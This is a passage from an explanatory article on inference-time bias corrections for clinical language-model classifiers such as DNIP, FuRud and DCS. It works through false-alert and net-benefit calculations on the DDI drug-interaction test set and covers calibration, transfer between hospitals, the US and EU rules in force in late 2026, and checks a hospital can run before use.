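For text, researchers have instead tried editing a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes input. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues looked for the activations that encode a patient's gender and race. Information about gender was concentrated in the middle layers. They could change the gender in patient descriptions the model wrote, and shift its predictions of a patient's risk of depression, by replacing activations in those layers. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change.

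These edits show that the model's internal representation of gender affects its clinical predictions, but not that removing this information would make error rates more equal. Sex is relevant to many diagnoses, so a model that can't use it might make more mistakes for everyone.

Ahsan and Wallace tested activation editing as a remedy in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into often interpretable features. In Google's Gemma-2 models, they found a feature that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to "incarceration". Strengthening it made the model rate a patient as more likely to become belligerent. Suppressing such features reduced bias in simple tests but helped much less on realistic clinical tasks.

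## Is it safe to use these corrections in medicine?

The published evidence doesn't support using DNIP, FuRud or DCS for decisions about patients. On DDI, roughly nine in ten of the interactions that Llama-2-13B reported after DNIP were false or of the wrong type. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods in a hospital. The risk is lower in work such as sorting journal articles, where a person can check the results before they affect anyone's care.

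### How many alerts would be right?

Suppose a drug-safety team runs Llama-2-13B with DNIP over the 5,716 drug pairs in the DDI test set and treats every answer except "none" as an alert. In the tests by Lin and You, recall for "none" averaged 42.1% after DNIP, so the model wrongly reported an interaction for the other 57.9% of the 4,737 null pairs:

$$4737 \times 0.579 \approx 2743 \text{ false alerts}$$

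The recalls for effect, mechanism, advice and int, in that order, give the number of interactions with the right type:

$$(360 \times 0.316) + (302 \times 0.328) + (221 \times 0.339) + (96 \times 0.316) \approx 318$$

The model mislabels the other 661 real interactions. The recalls don't show how many of these it labels as another interaction type, which would still raise an alert, and how many it labels "none". So the model raises between 3,061 and 3,722 alerts in total, and 8.5% to 10.4% of them give the correct interaction type.

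The correction, DNIP, does save work. Before it, the model reported an interaction for almost every pair, and 6.8% of its alerts were right. At one minute each, a pharmacist would need about 95 hours to read every pair and 51 to 62 hours to read the alerts that remain after DNIP. However, the number of interactions lost to DNIP is unknown and could be anywhere from none to 661 of the 979. Discarding 42% of the pairs at random would lose about 412. A drug-safety team would need to know how many interactions DNIP misses before it could rely on the filter.

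Many collections of text contain far fewer interactions than DDI. The second column of the table assumes 10,000 pairs, 2% of them with an interaction, and the same recall for every class.

| | DDI test set, 17% interactions | 10,000 pairs, 2% interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Null pairs | 4,737 | 9,800 |
| False alerts | 2,743 | 5,674 |
| Real interactions | 979 | 200 |
| Interactions with the right type | 318 | 65 |
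| Share of alerts that name the right interaction | 8.5–10.4% | 1.1% |

At 2% prevalence, about one alert in 90 is for the right interaction. The real proportion might be somewhat higher, because text with few interactions may contain more null pairs that are easy to recognise.

Newer models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and 80% precision on DDI, close to what GPT-4o's score suggests, and all its false alerts come from null pairs. It would raise a false alert for 4.1% of null pairs. If 2% of 10,000 pairs were interactions, the same classifier would find 160 of the 200 interactions and raise about 405 false alerts, so only 28% of its alerts would be right.

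### Class weights as error costs

Whether a classifier should report a doubtful interaction depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a pair has an interaction. Reporting one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alert. Answering "none" has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed interaction. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

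$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

DNIP's cut-off for two classes, w_none / (w_interaction + w_none), is the same as this one if

$$\frac{w_{\text{none}}}{w_{\text{interaction}}} = \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For example, weights of 1 for "none" and 0.2 for "interaction" set the cut-off at 83%. That would suit someone who thinks a false alert does five times as much harm as a missed interaction.

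With more than two classes, each weight acts as the penalty for missing that class, whatever wrong label the model gives instead. The earlier DNIP example used weights of 1 for "none", 0.5 for "advice" and 0.2 for "effect". A false alert therefore counts as twice as bad as missing an explicit warning about a drug combination ("advice"), which a drug-safety team would be very unlikely to accept.

Treating the weights as measures of how serious each kind of error is assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, and Llama-2's are not. If the model overestimates the probability of "effect" fivefold, a weight of 0.2 only corrects the overestimate. DNIP searches for a single weight per class that both corrects the probabilities and makes some errors count more than others, so nobody can tell how much of a weight serves each purpose.

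A hospital can first make the probabilities accurate and then choose a cut-off based on how bad each kind of error would be. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. For a cut-off of 20%, it's enough that cases scored above 20% have more than a 20% chance of an interaction and cases scored below it have less.

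Like COBias, class weights can't account for some wrong labels being worse than others. With five classes, there are 20 possible errors, but DNIP has only five weights. Setting a penalty for each error by hand would be laborious, and Flores and colleagues note that the number of penalties grows with the square of the number of classes.

Net benefit, a measure from medical decision analysis, requires the team to state how many false alerts it would accept to gain one correct alert. This number is k. The measure divides the number of false alerts by k and subtracts the result from the number of correct alerts. The usual definition also divides by the number of cases, but the table omits this step. The table shows net benefit for the DDI test set and counts an alert as correct only if it names the right type of interaction.

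| False alerts accepted per correct one (k) | Llama-2-13B, uncorrected | Llama-2-13B with DNIP | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −556 | −230 | 0 |
| 10 | −82 | 44 | 0 |
| 20 | 154 | 181 | 0 |
| 50 | 297 | 263 | 0 |

DNIP is the best of the three options only if the benefit of one correct alert offsets the harm of between about 9 and 27 false ones. Below 9, the team is better off without a classifier. Above 27, the uncorrected model is better because it gives more interactions the right type. If the team only needs to find interactions, not their type, the uncorrected model misses almost nothing, and the case for DNIP depends on how many real interactions it relabels as "none", which is unknown.

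Accuracy and F1 can't establish whether these corrections are safe to use in medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures for yes/no predictions. It finds that all the classification measures, including these two, are improper at clinically relevant cut-offs other than 50% or the prevalence, meaning they can give a wrong model a better score than the correct one.

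### Why equal recall is seldom the clinical aim

When comparing versions of DNIP, Lin and You preferred lower COBias and used accuracy to choose between versions with similar COBias. A hospital would rarely put COBias ahead of accuracy.

Suppose a team wants to find 90% of the drug interactions in a set of 10,000 drug pairs, where 2% of pairs have an interaction. If recall is 90% for every class, COBias is 0, but the model raises 980 false alerts from the 9,800 pairs with no interaction (null pairs) and 180 correct ones. For half of the alerts to be correct, recall for null pairs would have to be about 98%. The recall needed also differs between types of interaction. The team might insist on 95% for the warnings in "advice" and accept much less for the vaguer "int".

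The best argument for equal recall is that classifiers otherwise do poorly on rare classes, and a rare class can be the dangerous one. Lin and colleagues argue that accuracy gains should come from improving the weak classes rather than the strong ones. Their experiment supports the concern about rare classes, since correcting for error rate alone apparently made Llama-2-13B answer "none" for nearly every DDI pair.

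Clinical notes pose the same problem, even for fine-tuned models. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, Guellil, Andres and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find 12 conditions common in older people. The models did best on frequent conditions with clear wording, such as falls and delirium. Their scores were lower and less stable for rare conditions and rare details, such as whether a doctor only suspected the condition.

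The cut-off that gives two classes equal recall also gives the lowest worst-case error rate, which is useful when nobody knows how common each class will be. If recall is 80% for both classes, the error rate is 20% at any prevalence. If recall is 95% for one class and 60% for the other, the error rate can range from 5% to 40%, depending on prevalence. This guarantee matters less to a hospital that already knows that nearly all its pairs are null, or that thinks a missed interaction is much worse than a false alert.

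None of this justifies closing a gap by lowering the better scores, as DNIP did with "mechanism". A model can even score better on COBias while being worse for every class. A model with 70% recall for every class has a COBias of 0, while one with 95% for "advice" and 80% for the other four classes has a COBias of 6. Similarly, a hospital could close a gap between women and men just by missing more of the men's cases.

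A minimum recall for each dangerous class would protect patients more directly. The search could then pick the setting with the fewest false alerts among those that meet every minimum. If no setting does, the hospital learns that the model isn't good enough, even if its COBias is low.

### Moving a correction to another hospital

A hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere will usually have a different share of positive cases. With two classes, the prevalence adjustment described earlier can be written in terms of odds, as Flores and colleagues do. If the prevalence was π₀ where the developers calibrated the model and is π at the new hospital, a probability p becomes p′:

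$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}$$

Suppose interactions make up 17% of pairs at the first hospital and 2% at the second. A pair with a 60% probability of an interaction at the first hospital would have only about a 13% probability at the second. If the original cut-off was 50%, the second hospital would have to raise it to about 91% on the original scores to give false alarms and missed interactions the same relative weight.

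COBias does not detect this change. The formula assumes that each class contains the same kinds of text at both hospitals, which means that recall is also the same at both. A hospital that checked only COBias would miss that the share of alerts naming the right interaction had fallen from about 10% to 1%.

The hospital also has to estimate its own prevalence. If staff label 500 random pairs and find ten interactions, the estimate is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%.

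The assumption behind the formula is reasonable for some medical data, such as laboratory results, which a disease may affect similarly wherever the patient lives. It is less safe for clinical notes, because hospitals write them differently. Guellil and colleagues used 2,040 discharge summaries from one Scottish health board, and report that most similar datasets also come from particular institutions, whose terminology, documentation and patients differ. If doctors at one hospital write "unsteady on feet" where doctors at another write "high falls risk", a model may recognise one phrase and miss the other. Its recall then changes between hospitals, and adjusting for prevalence can't restore it.

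### Which answers should a person check?

A hospital that refers only doubtful cases to a person depends on the model's stated confidence, which a correction for label bias can distort.

Suppose a model gives accurate probabilities on text where 17% of pairs have an interaction, and staff then apply a correction that treats interactions and null pairs as equally common. The correction raises a 60% probability of an interaction to 88%. If the hospital sends every answer with less than 80% confidence to a pharmacist, the pharmacist will no longer check this pair, although 40% of such alerts are false. The correction also lowers a 90% probability that a pair is null to 65%, so the pharmacist has to check that pair unnecessarily.

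Studies of older kinds of prediction models have measured the harm from balancing classes. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, with and without resampling the training data to make the classes equal in size. Resampling didn't improve the models' ranking of patients by risk, and AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01. It also made the stated risks less accurate, raising the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080.

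Overestimating a patient's risk can lead to unnecessary treatment. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives the example of a model that overestimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, causing doctors to refer patients for specialised surgery too readily.

Those studies changed the training data of models that mostly used measurements and patient histories, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts and class weights. DNIP is easier to reverse than resampling. A hospital can keep the original probabilities, use the weights only to choose the label, and base referrals on a separately calibrated score. FuRud and DCS are harder to reverse because their triangular functions can turn many different probabilities into 0. Staff would have to keep the original values and still test how often each final answer was right.

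### Evidence from care settings

No published study appears to have tested an inference-time correction for label or group bias in a language model prospectively, at several hospitals, or in routine care. The closest evidence comes from corrections to other clinical models and tests of language models on written cases.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that a research team found that a classifier for opioid misuse missed cases at different rates in different ethnic groups. To correct this, the team tried a separate cut-off for each racial group and then recalibrated the scores within each group. These changes only partly reduced the inequities in who would be referred for treatment and education.

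Another method did better on calibration. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes work by Barda and colleagues, who repeatedly adjusted the predictions of two risk scores until results for different patient groups were within a set distance of one another. For a cardiovascular risk score, a measure of overall calibration improved from 1.247 to 1.039. Adjusting a finished model can therefore help, but this model estimated risk from patient characteristics and didn't classify text.

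Reviews of the wider field report many successes, mostly on measures of model performance. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* covers 15 studies that tried to reduce bias in models built on health records. Twelve reported better performance afterwards, two found little change and one had mixed results. Better performance on a dataset isn't the same as better care, and researchers may be less likely to publish corrections that failed.

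Few studies of language models in mental health discuss what happens after deployment. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024, most of which used models related to BERT to detect depression in social media posts. Only 31 mentioned any issue that would arise after deployment, and only 76 had an author with a medical affiliation.

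Work on the newest models has used invented patients. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested two ways to reduce the effect of stigmatising language on nine frontier models. One was to set the models' reasoning effort as high as possible, and the other was to have each model rewrite the case in neutral language before making a decision. A model may drop or invent a clinical fact when it rewrites a case, a risk that class weights don't carry. The researchers told the models to keep all objective information and refined the instructions with clinical experts. A hospital would also have to compare the rewritten notes with the originals.

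### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises the four criteria for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a clinician's decision rather than drive it, and must let the clinician understand the reasons for its output.

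The FDA's 2026 guidance is somewhat looser than the version it replaced. Covington, a law firm, explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA now chooses not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Katten, another law firm, warns in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* that developers should still expect device regulation if their software gives time-critical instructions or hides its logic. A drug interaction checker that shows a pharmacist the sentence behind each alert therefore has a better chance of exemption than one that shows only a label and an adjusted probability.

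The European Union's AI Act will impose stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including managing risks, checking data for bias and allowing human oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment this year moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. The deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028. Existing law on medical devices applies in the meantime. European standards bodies had published only one of the supporting standards by October 2026.

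Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The 2024 rule that implements it (GovInfo) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI or other such tools in care. A federal court has since struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity. The US health department said in a June 2026 notice that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026), so the duty on decision support tools appears to remain in force.

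The table shows how these rules probably apply to different uses. The details of a product can change the answer.

| Use | FDA device rules | EU high-risk rules | Section 1557 rule on decision tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting journal sentences for a drug database | usually exempt | usually exempt | usually exempt |
| Assigning billing codes to notes | exempt as administrative software | usually exempt | usually exempt, but the general ban on discrimination applies |
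| Advising clinicians about a patient | exempt only if all four criteria are met | apply from August 2028 if the software is a device that needs outside assessment | applies |
| Emergency triage | likely to apply | apply from December 2027 | applies |

None of these rules sets a maximum COBias or requires equal recall across labels. Bias between demographic groups matters much more legally. A classifier that reads notes also receives the patient's race, sex and age whenever the notes mention them, so a hospital can't assume Section 1557 is irrelevant just because the software has no field for race.

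### Checks before use

A hospital should first find out whether it needs the correction. It can use its own labelled cases to compare the corrected model with a newer uncorrected model, a small fine-tuned model and a simple change of cut-off. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes adjustments to a finished model as most suitable when an organisation can't change the model, for example because a vendor supplies it. Many hospitals that use commercial language models are in that position, but DNIP, FuRud and DCS also need label probabilities, which the vendor may not provide.

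Before anyone fits the correction, clinicians should decide how many false alerts they would accept to find one real case and set the lowest acceptable recall for each dangerous class. Otherwise the developers will make those decisions when they choose how much weight to give COBias. The test report should include the full confusion matrix, precision at the hospital's own prevalence, net benefit, and a plot comparing stated confidence with how often the answers were right.

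Testing rare classes takes a lot of data. To measure a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 true cases. If 2% of drug pairs have an interaction and "advice" makes up the same share of interactions as in DDI, staff would have to label about 31,000 randomly chosen pairs to find 140 "advice" pairs. They can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the pairs that the model flags, as long as they also check a random sample of those it labels "none" and weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. None of these test cases should come from the optimisation set.

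The hospital should compare recall and false alerts between patient groups before and after the correction, with confidence intervals. If it also runs a demographic swap test, it needs a second test with changes that should alter the model's output, because a model could pass the swap test by ignoring everything staff add to a note.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) includes such a control for a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model chose a more urgent triage level in 94.6% of cases when the researchers added that the patient was blue from lack of oxygen and needed immediate help to breathe, and in 85.8% when they added that the patient was having a seizure on arrival. The triage level didn't change in the other 14.2% of seizure cases. Some of those patients may already have been at the most urgent level, but a hospital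 would have to check every case to be sure.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on new notes for several weeks while staff work as usual, without seeing its answers. Reviewers can then count the alerts it would have raised and the cases it would have missed. Ideally, a second hospital would run the same trial before either relied on the results.

Finally, the hospital needs to record the exact model version, prompt, in-context examples and weights it tested, and repeat the tests whenever any of them changes. After launch, someone also has to keep checking a random sample of the "none" answers, and must have the authority to switch the system off if recall for a dangerous class falls below the agreed minimum.
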